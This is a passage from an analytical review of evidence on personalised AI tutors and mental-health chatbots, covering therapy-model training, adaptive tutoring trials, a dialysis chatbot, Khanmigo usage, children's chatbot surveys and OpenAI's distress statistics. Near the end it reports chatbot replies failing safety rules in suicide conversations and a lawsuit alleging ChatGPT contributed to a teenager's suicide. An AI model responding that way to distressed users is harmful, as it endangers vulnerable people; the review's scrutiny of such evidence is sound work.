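In the maternal trial, people who used the chatbot more slept longer but were also more anxious. Anxious people may have had more questions, or the chatbot's answers may have given users more to worry about. An analysis that only compares heavy and light users can't show which explanation is right.

Users' trust in a chatbot is similarly hard to interpret. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy rate theirs with a therapist. Schoshani and colleagues found that students who felt a stronger bond with the AI used it more, and that a stronger bond was indirectly linked to improvement in symptoms. This is some evidence that the bond matters, but people who are already improving may also feel warmer towards the app.

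### Training a therapy model for warmth and safety

If patients prefer warm replies, training a model on their preferences will make it warmer but may not make it safer. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this conflict in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*. They surveyed 335 people who had had a mental disorder in the past two years, and 62.7% gave empathy the highest priority among the qualities they wanted from a therapist.

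The team turned some of these answers into patient profiles and had GPT-5 play the patients and rank replies to real posts from mental health forums on Reddit. They used the rankings to train a small open model, Mistral 7B, towards up to six goals: empathy, safety, active listening, trust, respect for the patient's autonomy, and support for changes that patients want to make themselves.

The simplest version used two goals with equal weight. In effect, it trained the model towards replies with a high value of

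score = 0.5 × empathy + 0.5 × safety

If reply A scores two points higher than reply B on empathy but three points lower on safety, its overall score is half a point lower (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5), so training favours B. Training would favour A if empathy were the only goal.

The researchers then compared seven models in pairs, with GPT-5 again playing the patients and choosing the better reply to 600 new posts:

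| Goals in training | Comparisons won on empathy | Comparisons won on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

Adding safety as a goal lowered the model's win rate on empathy by 16 points and raised its win rate on safety by about 15. A win rate measures how often a model beat its rivals, so 62.6% on safety doesn't mean that 62.6% of its replies were safe, because a dangerous reply can win against another dangerous reply.

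In a second round against three other models, the model trained on all six goals won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference. It won 52.3% on safety, compared with 46.8% for the untrained model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues think the extra goals left less training effort for each one.

They also argue that safety must be a "hard constraint", but their formula lets warmth make up for lost safety. If reply A were five points warmer and three points less safe, it would score one point higher than reply B, and training would favour it. A hard constraint would reject any reply below a minimum level of safety, however warm it was. A developer should want that constraint when a user says she has stopped eating.

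Six licensed clinicians compared the six-goal model with the untrained one on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model on every criterion, but by smaller margins on safety and overall preference. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance on safety (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement) and barely more than chance on overall preference (0.05). The clinicians didn't compare the empathy-only model with the others, so the measured trade-off between empathy and safety is based on GPT-5's judgement.

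This training produced a single model for everyone, although the paper's title includes the word "personalized". The simulated patients' votes on the replies set the direction of training, so a patient who wanted blunt advice would get the warm replies that most others preferred. The researchers could have trained models with different weights for different patients, but they would still have needed to find out whether those patients got better.

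### What the trials say about under-18s

The fourteen-year-old who hadn't eaten since yesterday would have been too young for the Therabot trial, although it included people with eating problems. The Flourish trial enrolled undergraduates. The maternal trial accepted participants aged 14 or over, but their average age was 32.6 (standard deviation 5.1), so very few, if any, can have been teenagers.

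eMHIC's *Guided Chatbot Intervention Reduces Anxiety and Depression Among Young People in Jordan* describes a trial of a World Health Organization chatbot called STARS. The S and A in its full name stand for "Sustainable" and, later, "Adolescents", but all 344 participants were aged 18 to 21. They got either ten chatbot sessions with five short weekly calls from a trained helper, or an improved version of usual care. After three months, anxiety and depression had fallen significantly more in the chatbot group. This is encouraging evidence about people only slightly older than schoolchildren, with a better comparison than a waiting list. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the calls.

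Trials with children are rare but do exist. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, found 20 studies of chatbots and similar programs. Sixteen were aimed at the general population and five at vulnerable or underserved groups, including one for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. A study of attention problems provides little evidence about teenagers who are suicidal or starving themselves.

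Three in four teenagers already use AI for companionship and emotional support, according to Common Sense Media and Stanford Brainstorm Lab (2025). They tested four general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, on 13 mental health conditions common in teenagers. Such tests can't show whether teenagers who use the chatbots get better or worse.

Results from adults may not apply to teenagers, even if the same software gives the same replies. An adult in the Therabot trial could decide for herself to join, and staff could contact her directly when a message worried them. With a fourteen-year-old, staff would also have to decide whether to tell her parents. She might write less honestly if she knew staff might tell them, and a trial with adults can't measure the size of that effect.

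## Experiments that vary only the personalisation

Trials that compare Therabot with a waiting list, or an AI tutor with ordinary lessons, can't show that personalisation caused a gain, because the whole benefit might come from advice or explanations that the software would give to anybody.

Suppose a class would average 60 on a test with no tutor, 65 with a tutor that treats everyone alike, and 66 with the same tutor once it adapts to each student. A trial comparing the adaptive tutor with no tutor would show a gain of six points, but only one of those points comes from personalisation. To measure that one-point gain, researchers have to give everyone the same tutor and randomly choose whose tutor adapts.

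This design requires large trials because the number of students needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. Detecting a one-point gain as reliably as a six-point gain takes about 36 times as many students. The design also can't show whether the product is worth using, because that requires a comparison group without it. If the two versions averaged 55 and 56, the adaptive one would still lead by one point, even though both would be worse than no tutor.

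Developers often skip this comparison. *Learning Context Matters* (2026) criticises much of the research on language-model tutors for assuming that a tutor will personalise its teaching once it has information about the learner, without measuring whether the information changes what the tutor plans to teach. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of such tutors, similarly distinguishes tutors that have adaptive components from tutors that adapt in a closed loop, where the student's responses change the teaching that follows.

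### How a learner model estimates what a student knows

Most experiments of this kind vary the difficulty of practice problems. To choose a suitable problem, the software needs a learner model. A popular method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either has or hasn't learned a skill, and it updates the probability that she has after every answer. It uses four numbers, which for the fourteen-year-old and her brackets might be:

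- **Prior, 0.40:** the probability that she already knows how to expand brackets.
- **Slip, 0.10:** the probability that she answers wrongly even though she knows how.
- **Guess, 0.20:** the probability that she answers correctly without knowing how.
- **Learning rate, 0.15:** the probability that she learns the skill from this problem if she didn't know it before.

Imagine 100 students like her. Forty know the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly while four slip. Sixty don't know it, and 12 of them guess correctly. So 48 students answer correctly, and 36 of those know the skill:

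P(knows, given a correct answer) = (0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

She may also have learned something from the problem. The model therefore adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which raises the estimate to 0.79.

If she answers wrongly, she is one of 52 students who do, and only four of them know the skill. The estimated probability that she knows it falls to 4/52, or 0.08. Because she may have learned from the mistake, 15% of the remaining 0.92 is then added, which raises the estimate to 0.22.

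A second correct answer would raise the estimate from 0.79 to 0.95, so a tutor with a threshold of 0.95 would move her to harder problems after two correct answers in a row. But the model doesn't account for how she went wrong, so writing 3x − 4 = 18 lowers the estimate by the same amount as leaving the page blank, even though it shows exactly what she has misunderstood.

### A Python course in Taipei

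In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a large trial that varied only the order of practice problems. The trial ran from January to June 2025 at ten high schools in Taipei, where students took a five-month Python programming course. They watched recorded lectures, practised on a website and could ask a GPT-4o chatbot for help at any time. The chatbot was instructed to withhold the answer until a student had made a substantial effort.

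The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. In one, practice problems followed a fixed order from easy to hard. In the other, an algorithm chose whether the next problem would be easy, medium, hard or very hard. Both groups had the same lectures, chatbot and problem bank, and everyone had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each of the ten modules. At the end they took a two-hour exam on paper, with no devices.

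Bayesian knowledge tracing would have worked badly in this course. Students rarely got a program right the first time, often because of a typing error, and they couldn't move on until they had got it right. Almost nobody would seem to learn anything if the method used their first tries, and using their final answers instead would make every student seem to know everything.

Chung and colleagues instead estimated how many serious attempts a student needed. A language model read successive versions of the student's code and counted only changes to its logic or function. Adding a check that a number lies between 0 and 255 would count as a new attempt, but adding a space would not.

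Their learner model describes a student in each module with three numbers: the effort she needs at the start, the effort she will still need once she has mastered the material (the floor), and her learning speed. Effort here means roughly the number of serious attempts she would need on an easy problem. After each problem, the model updates it:

new effort = floor + (old effort − floor) × e^(−speed × (1.2 + level))

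The difficulty level runs from 0 for an easy problem to 3 for a very hard one, so the formula assumes that harder problems teach more. Suppose two students start at 4 attempts with a floor of 1, and each does a medium problem. The effort falls to 1 + 3 × e^(−0.66), or about 2.6 attempts, for a fast learner with a speed of 0.3, but only to 3.4 for a slow learner with a speed of 0.1.

The software doesn't know in advance which kind of student it has. It uses a particle filter, which keeps a list of possible students, each with a probability, and raises the probability of those whose predicted behaviour fits what the real student does. In the example, the model predicts about 4.6 serious attempts on the medium problem from the fast learner and 6.1 from the slow one. If both start at a probability of 0.50, the probability that the student is the fast learner rises to 0.66 if she needs three attempts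 and falls to 0.32 if she needs eight.

Conversations with the chatbot affect the starting probabilities. A language model scores the conversations from 1 to 10, giving higher scores to students who ask what a line of code means than to those who ask for the answer. A separate prediction model combines this score with the student's earlier work to estimate whether the student will learn quickly. In data from a pilot study, the prediction model ranked a random fast learner above a random slow one 64% of the time without signals of this kind and 72% of the time with them, compared with 50% for guessing.

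After every problem, the software chooses the level of the next one. For each of the four levels, it simulates 50 possible runs of ten problems that start at that level, then picks the level with the best average score. A simulated problem scores 1 if its level is the one the researchers consider right for that student at that point, and 0.25 less for each level it is off. After the first medium problem in the example, the right level would be medium again for the fast learner but easy for the slow one.

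The algorithm is therefore designed to give students what the researchers consider a suitable challenge, in line with the idea of desirable difficulties, and not to raise exam scores directly. The exam was a separate test of that idea. A good exam score was also close to what the students themselves wanted, since The Hechinger Report notes that they had all volunteered, and the certificate could support a college application.

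### How much the students gained

Students with the adaptive order did better on the exam:

| Students | Gain from adaptive order | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 770 in the main analysis | 0.156 SD | 0.031 |
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 SD | 0.012 |
| Students with some Python | 0.008 SD | 0.941 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 SD | 0.045 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 SD | 0.752 |

After adjustment for school, grade and background, the overall gain was 0.150 SD, or 3.5 points on a 100-point exam. The exam was hard, and the fixed-order group averaged about 32 points. The standard error of 0.067 gives a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

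The result also depends on which students the researchers counted. Of the 1,047 who enrolled, they excluded 94 who had no exam score and 29 suspected of cheating, all 29 from one classroom where students had misunderstood the instructions. They had planned both exclusions before the trial. They also excluded 154 final-year students, which they had not planned. When those 154 are included, the gain falls to between 0.114 and 0.116 SD and is just short of statistical significance.

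Chung and colleagues had a good reason to exclude final-year students, who took a shortened course in which technical delays kept the algorithm from starting until about halfway through. But the researchers decided on this exclusion after making their plan, and the headline result is statistically significant only with it. Their plan also included a separate group of university students, whom they dropped because of similar delays. Roughly equal shares of the adaptive and fixed groups left the analysis (26.2% and 26.7%), which makes it less likely that the exclusions favoured one group.

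The trial offers at best suggestive evidence that beginners gained more than experienced students. A significant result for one group and a non-significant result for the other don't establish a difference between them. The researchers tested the difference directly and estimated it at 0.249 SD (p = 0.066). The evidence for a difference between school types was weaker still (p = 0.328). It is plausible that beginners gained more, because a fixed order is more likely to be wrong for someone who learns unusually slowly or quickly, while a student who already knows some Python may cope with any order, but the trial supports this only as a hypothesis to test again.

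The paper also describes the gain as equivalent to as much as "6-9 months of schooling", which is 0.15 SD divided by estimates that students in high-performing school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. A gain of 3.5 points in 100 is a more useful description, because the exam was a narrow test of a single five-month course that had just ended, which makes large effects easier to get. The conversion is also imprecise, since applying it to the ends of the 95% interval gives a range from less than one month to about 17 months.

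Even that gain doesn't show whether the chatbot helped, because both groups had it. Chung and colleagues did randomly assign each student's chatbot one of three teaching styles, but found no meaningful difference in exam scores between the styles.

### Better fit, harder problems or more practice

The trial held the lectures and the chatbot constant, but the adaptive group got harder problems on average. Its students may have done better because the problems were harder, whether or not they suited each student. The trial therefore may not isolate the effect of personalised homework, although Knowledge at Wharton's *How personalized AI tutors can help students learn* says it does because everything else was held constant.

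The team used its pilot study, in which some students got problems of random difficulty, to try to rule out harder problems as the whole explanation. Raising the average difficulty by one level was associated with a score 0.417 SD higher, but the estimate came from 28 students and had a standard error of 0.358, so it is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one. The pilot also suggested that harder problems mainly help students who already know some Python, whereas beginners gained most in the main trial. This suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole gain, though the pilot was too small to settle the question.

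In the researchers' own simulations, the algorithm gave fast learners problems with an average difficulty of 2.76 on a scale from 0 to 3, and slow learners 2.68, compared with 0.80 for a fixed order. It mostly gave everyone harder problems sooner. A version that knew each simulated student's true learning speed would have given slow learners 2.27. The real trial required everyone to do some harder problems, so the difficulty must have differed less between the two groups than in the simulations.

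A better control would give each student in the comparison group the exact sequence of problems that the algorithm chose for another student. Both groups would then get equally hard problems, but only one group would get problems chosen for each individual student.

Chung and colleagues favour another explanation, that the adaptive order kept students engaged. The two groups finished about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive order spent more time and made about 77 more attempts over the course. Their conversations with the chatbot also scored higher when rated by a language model. To estimate how much of the gain the extra time explains, the researchers combined the amount of extra time with how strongly time predicted exam scores. This gave an indirect effect of 0.193 SD through time and a direct effect of −0.031 SD, for a total of 0.162 SD. The same calculation for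 attempts gave an indirect effect of 0.153 SD and a direct effect of 0.009 SD.

On these figures, extra practice explains the whole gain, but the method has a serious weakness because the researchers randomised the order of problems, not how long students practised. A student determined to get the certificate will practise longer and may also listen more carefully to the lectures, and the calculation would count her whole advantage as an effect of practice time. Chung and colleagues accept that the result may not be causal, and calculate that it would disappear if unmeasured influences on practice and on exam scores had a correlation of only about 0.3. Hard problems also take longer, so extra time isn't necessarily a sign of enthusiasm.

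According to the paper, the adaptive order didn't increase instruction time, but students spent more of their own time practising. If the explanation is right, the gain depended on that extra time. A volunteer who wants a certificate might gladly give it, but the girl with twelve bracket problems at ten at night might not.

The trial also doesn't show how much the chatbot conversations contributed to the algorithm, although the paper presents them as a valuable signal. Testing that would require a third group whose algorithm didn't use the chats. In the simulations, removing all the signals derived from a language model's analysis lowered the algorithm's average score only from 0.942 to 0.935, where 1 is the maximum.

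### Other trials of adaptive teaching

A trial in Rajasthan, India, used the same design with older software. de Barros and Ganimian (2023), in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, randomly assigned 1,528 students in grades six to eight at 15 public schools to two versions of a maths program. One version gave students exercises at the level they had reached, and the other gave them only exercises for their school grade. In the journal version, Ganimian and de Barros (2023) report no average effect on maths scores after nine months. But students who started with low scores did 0.22 SD better with exercises at their own level than with exercises for their grade.

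This makes sense, because grade-level exercises are least suitable for students who are several years behind. The study took place in "model" schools, and Brookings' *Does instructing students at the right level truly drive the impacts* says that learning gaps are probably smaller there than in ordinary government schools. Personalisation might therefore help more in ordinary schools. Use of the program also varied a lot from week to week, according to J-PAL's *The Impacts of Computer-Based Individualized Instruction on Math Learning in India*, perhaps because classrooms or computers weren't always available.

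*Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) reports a larger Indian trial, which tested personalised learning software as a whole programme within the public school timetable. After 18 months, students with the programme scored 0.22 SD higher in maths and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi. The software is adaptive, but the adaptation may not explain these gains, since turning it off in the model schools trial made no difference to the average student. The two trials differed in schools and length, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't reliably estimate what the adaptation added.

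In the rural China trial, too, adaptive maths software did no better than an ordinary version. Chung and colleagues list 31 earlier comparisons of adaptive learning with some alternative. By their account, 14 found a significant benefit, 12 found none, and five had mixed or conditional results. Several of the 14 compared the adaptive method with problems in random order, which is a weak comparison because few teachers would choose it. Five trials, with 69 to 212 students each, compared adaptive maths practice with other rules for ordering the problems, such as from easy to hard, and none found a significant difference. With so few students, they could easily have missed a gain like the one in Taipei. A 2024 trial with 265 second graders did find a benefit over an order chosen by a human expert.

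All of these trials adapted which exercise came next. A language model can also adapt the explanation, and Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested whether that helps. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't yet turn a word problem about fencing into an equation, and randomly assigned them to four kinds of feedback. After each answer, people saw one of the following:

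- the correct equation alone
- the correct equation with a standard explanation and a diagram
- the same material, plus two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about their own mistake if they had made one
- a conversation in which Gemini 3.5 Flash asked guiding questions until they could correct the equation themselves

In one problem, 500 feet of fencing goes around a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The standard explanation was the same for everyone. With the personalised version, someone who wrote 2x + 2y = 500 would also learn that they had left out the gate.

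The researchers found no evidence that the personalised explanation worked better than the standard one, and neither explanation was reliably better than just seeing the correct answer. With only 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 SD. The result is still plausible, because someone who has just written the equation without the gate can compare it with the correct one and see what is missing. A personalised explanation may be more useful for a mistake that is harder to spot, such as the girl's failure to multiply the 4.

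On test questions similar to the practice, people who answered guiding questions scored 0.24 SD higher than those who got either explanation. They corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation and found the session more interesting and less frustrating, even though it took nearly twice as long. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so they are less likely to have been looking for one. The result doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the questions adapted to each person's answers but also gave people more practice and more time. A comparison with a fixed series of questions of the same length would show how much the adapting added.

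### A kidney chatbot with and without patients' test results

Personalisation is more likely to matter for health information, because the same answer can be right for one patient and dangerous for another. For example, most people can safely eat bananas, but a person on dialysis may need to avoid them because their kidneys no longer clear potassium properly.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients*, compared a personalised chatbot with a general one among dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals between October and December 2025. Both chatbots were built on GPT-4o and retrieved passages from the same collection of kidney guidelines. The personalised one also had the patient's test results, other illnesses and medicines, and checked its advice against safety rules for that patient. When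 a patient asked about bananas, the general chatbot said they are high in potassium and that people with kidney disease should limit them. The personalised chatbot asked for a recent potassium result if it had none. Given a high value of 5.8, it advised against bananas and suggested other foods, with portion sizes.

The researchers randomly assigned 45 patients to the personalised chatbot, the general one or standard care without a chatbot. They had hoped for 60. Three dropped out, leaving 14 in each group. Patients with a chatbot didn't know which version they had. The main outcome was how much information patients felt they still needed, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent), with a single question for each subject. A lower score is better. The average scores at the start and after four weeks were:

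| Subject | Personalised chatbot | General chatbot | Standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 3.8 to 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | 3.6 to 3.7 |
| Diet | 3.6 to 2.9 | 3.3 to 3.9 | 3.9 to 3.6 |
| Test results and symptoms | 3.2 to 3.4 | 3.2 to 3.9 | 3.4 to 3.7 |

For both medicines and diet, patients with the personalised chatbot ended 0.86 SD below those with the general one (95% interval −1.63 to −0.08). Since both chatbots used the same model and guidelines, this is direct evidence that using patients' own data made a difference. But the interval includes both trivial and very large effects. With 14 people in each group, a difference must be at least roughly 0.8 SD to reach significance, so any significant result from such a small trial will look large.

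The personalised chatbot did not do significantly better than standard care. The differences were −0.64 SD for medicines (−1.39 to 0.12) and −0.54 SD for diet (−1.30 to 0.21). Both favoured the chatbot, and Hwang and colleagues estimate that a trial with 50 to 55 people per group could detect effects of this size.

Part of the personalised chatbot's advantage over the general one might come from the general one making things worse, but the data don't establish this. Hwang and colleagues conclude that general systems "tend to increase information needs without meeting them". Patients with the general chatbot ended 0.13 SD above standard care for medicines (−0.61 to 0.87) and 0.27 SD above it for diet (−0.47 to 1.01). Neither difference was significant, and both intervals include substantial benefit and substantial harm.

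The apparent rise in the general group is also partly due to its low starting point. Its patients happened to start with low needs for information about medicines, averaging 2.9 against 3.8 in the personalised group, and unusually low scores tend to move back towards the average. The main statistical test adjusted for starting scores, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison between the two chatbots, but it makes the opposite trends in the table look larger than they are. The researchers also describe the standard-care group's changes as smaller than 0.2 points, although its average for diet fell by about 0.3.

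The final scores for medicines and diet are also odd, because their averages and standard deviations are identical to two decimal places in each of the two chatbot groups. Hwang and colleagues say this isn't a data-entry error and attribute it to patients giving similar answers to the two questions. That is possible, but strong correlation alone doesn't make averages identical, and the reported correlations, from 0.49 to 0.85, are low enough that many patients could have answered the two questions differently. Publishing the individual answers would settle the matter. Until then, it is safer to treat the two significant results as one.

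This outcome is also ambiguous, because a patient may feel she needs less information either because the chatbot answered her questions or because it wrongly reassured her. The groups didn't differ significantly in their knowledge of kidney disease, their confidence in managing it or how well they kept to treatment, though four weeks may be too short to change these. Patients rated the personalised chatbot slightly lower than the general one for usability and trust, but these differences could easily be chance.

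Interviews with nine of the patients suggest how the personalised version might have helped. A man who asked the general chatbot 89 questions said he had to keep following up because many replies were too general. A woman who also used the general chatbot believed it was personalised, because she had told it she was on dialysis before asking about food. She would still have preferred a chatbot that already knew. Patients who know which facts matter can partly personalise a general assistant themselves, so connecting records may most benefit those who don't know what to mention.

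A larger trial could test that by asking patients at the start which of their results affect what they can eat. It should also measure their blood potassium and phosphorus, which dialysis clinics can check regardless of how well informed a patient feels.

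## What records of use and reported harms show

The kidney chatbot trial ended with 42 patients, all of whom knew they were in a study. OpenAI's records cover hundreds of millions of people who decided when to use ChatGPT and what to ask it. Usage records and surveys show how people use an assistant when no researcher is prompting them. Court papers and medical case reports describe one person in far more detail. These records, surveys and reports have no comparison group, which limits what they can show about cause and effect.

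### How many students used Khanmigo

Access to Khanmigo grew quickly. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant* (2023) reported that 28,000 students and teachers in more than 30 American school districts were trying it that November. By Khan Academy's count, it reached about 68,200 students in 53 districts over the 2023-24 school year. A year later, the figure for its district programme was 770,000 students.

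Khan Academy's annual report for 2024-25, *Imagine a world where every learner thrives*, gives a worldwide total of 2.0 million Khanmigo users, up 731% in a year. The total includes anyone who "had access to Khanmigo at any point" during the year, whether or not they opened the tutor. Nearly half were teachers with free accounts.

Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, from spring 2026, reports that only around 15% of students with access engage with Khanmigo. It doesn't define "engage", so the 15% could include both students who use it every week and students who tried it twice. The same page reports an average of 269,000 interactions each weekday. If 770,000 students still had access, that would be at most about one interaction per weekday for every three students, since teachers and parents may account for some of the total.

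A company could truthfully report very different levels of use depending on the measure it chose. In the Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and Low found that 96% of students had tried Khanmigo at some point, but the median student wrote to it on only one practice day in three.

In the 2026 interview that WSB-TV carried, Khan said of Khanmigo, "For a lot of students, it was a non-event." He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which most won't do. DiCerbo had hoped that AI would fit lessons to each student's needs and interests, and said this hadn't happened. Khan later disputed that AI tutoring had failed, because he had been talking about the first version.

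Students may ignore a tutor for at least two reasons, and records of use don't show which. The tutor may not help them, or it may make them think when another chatbot would simply do the work. Kristen Musall teaches geometry at an Indiana school that adopted Khanmigo early. Her students were frustrated that it sometimes made mistakes and that it wouldn't give them the answer. She no longer uses it in class. Her district's superintendent likes it because children can get help at home without being given the answer.

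### Giving the tutor a student's record

Khan Academy decided in January 2025 to rebuild Khanmigo. It piloted the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts during 2025-26 and planned to give it to all its district partners in summer 2026. Khanmigo is now built into the practice exercises and offers help without being asked. It gives gentle hints before a student submits an answer and can explain more directly after a wrong one, which relaxes its original rule against giving answers.

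The new Khanmigo also receives data on which skills a student has mastered. If the data showed that the girl with the brackets had mastered one-step equations but not multiplying out, it could offer her a short review before the next problem. Khan Academy's *Built in the Open* reports praise for the pilot from teachers and students but gives no test scores.

There is better evidence from a series of A/B tests, in which some students get a changed version of a product while others keep the existing one. Khan Academy ran about 20 of these between October 2025 and April 2026. Its main outcome for the tests of student data was whether a student got the very next problem on the same skill right, in the same session and without help. Two additions improved it:

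| What Khanmigo received | Tutoring conversations | Gain on the next problem | Estimated chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's recent right and wrong answers | 608,000 | 3.4% | 97.5% |
| Prerequisite skills not yet mastered, with a prompt to offer a review | 1.36 million | 2.7% | 98.5% |

Other additions helped less. Example problems of different types had no effect, and raw logs of the current session didn't help. Cleaner logs of the previous 24 hours raised an automated rating of how actively students were thinking by about 5%.

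These tests compare the same tutor with and without information about the student, so they bear directly on personalisation. The gains look real but small. Khan Academy adds them together as a "six-percentage-point improvement", which suggests that if 60 students in 100 would have solved the next problem before, about 66 would now. Adding the gains assumes that they don't overlap, but a student's wrong answers and her missing prerequisites are partly the same information. If the 3.4% is a relative increase in the success rate, not a rise in percentage points, the first change would take 60 students only to about 62.

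Khan Academy adopts a change when its software gives it more than a 95% chance of being better, a standard that roughly one useless change in 20 would pass by luck. The next problem also comes minutes after the help, so a student could solve it and still fail a test later that week. The gain goes only to students who talk to Khanmigo. It is more important to know whether the rebuilt version has raised that share from 15%, but Khan Academy doesn't report this in its accounts of the pilot.

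### From homework to health

Students who ignore a school's tutor usually have a general chatbot available. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. It found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. When asked which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and only 4% named an educational tool. Common Sense Media later rated ChatGPT's teen version an unacceptable risk.

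British figures are at least as high. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, and 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the past six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% as the figure for ages 11 to 17. About a third of the children who used chatbots did so daily. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (24 November 2026) reports that about two-thirds of adults use chatbots.

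Schoolwork is one of the main uses, but many children also ask about themselves. Among the American children who used any kind of AI, the shares who had ever used it for each purpose were:

| Purpose | Ages 9 to 12 | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Across all ages, 85% of respondents had used AI for schoolwork and 57% for health. Those shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% must have used it for both. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, at least 69% had. They may not have used the same program for both, because the survey counted AI summaries in search results as well as chatbots. But ChatGPT was used so much more than anything else that one system must often serve as both tutor and health adviser.

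A survey can't show how a conversation moves from one subject to the other. Children of the Digital Age gives an invented but believable example, in which a pupil finishes a maths exercise and then asks the chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to her, with nothing on the screen to mark the change. A developer that tests its tutor only on algebra and its health product only on symptoms could miss a pupil who mentions, halfway through a set of algebra problems, that she hasn't eaten since yesterday.

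Survey results depend heavily on what people are asked. Ofcom found that 9% of child users turned to chatbots for company or someone to talk to, while 37% of American AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems. A child who asks for advice about a quarrel might not describe that as seeking company. *Talking to machines*, a survey of 1,950 Australian children by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 33% of those who had used an AI assistant or companion had asked about their physical health.

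Children with difficulties seem to use AI more. In the American survey, 56% of those who struggle to stay focused on assignments used it for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of the others. Among AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes, 45% had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31% of those who rarely felt lonely. In Britain, Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) found that half of vulnerable children who used chatbots said using one was like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all child users. One in eight child users talked to chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to.

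Common Sense Media notes that one survey can't show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI. Either way, a developer who tests safety on typical children will under-represent the ones who use the product most.

### Forty million people a day

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 40 million people, counting users of all ages, ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day. One in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users did so each week, or about 200 million people. OpenAI's broader weekly count, which includes wellness questions according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), grew by about 30% between January and July, so the daily number is probably higher now too.

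The company took these numbers from anonymised messages, so they are better evidence of what people ask than a survey that relies on memory. But "healthcare" covers insurance and billing as well as symptoms, and the total doesn't show how many people asked for advice that could hurt them if it were wrong.

OpenAI also reports that seven in ten American health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm, and takes this as a sign that people need help when clinics are closed. But if people asked at a constant rate day and night, 63% of conversations would fall outside those hours, or 73% if weekends count as closed. Because people sleep for part of that time, OpenAI's figure may still reflect some extra demand in the evening, but it doesn't show that people who asked outside clinic hours couldn't get care.

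### Signs of distress in ChatGPT's records

In October 2025, the company estimated how many users show signs of serious distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), in a given week:

- 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT

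Among 800 million users, these groups would be about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some people are in more than one group, so adding the numbers would count them more than once.

To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had clinicians review them, and used them to detect matching conversations. Such rare problems are hard to measure this way. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide. If the software catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 600 of the other 999,000, it will flag 1,500 people, or 0.15%. That matches OpenAI's figure, but the true rate would be 0.10%, and two in five flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty but doesn't give its error rates. The estimate could also be too low, because some people in danger never type anything explicit.

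The figures aren't broken down by age, and they don't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone. People in crisis would be among its users even if it had no effect on them.

OpenAI separately used automated scoring to test replies in more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. By that scoring, an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released in August. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is still some dispute about what counts as a good reply.

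### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Neither side disputes these events, but they disagree about what the conversations mean and whether the conversations contributed to his death.

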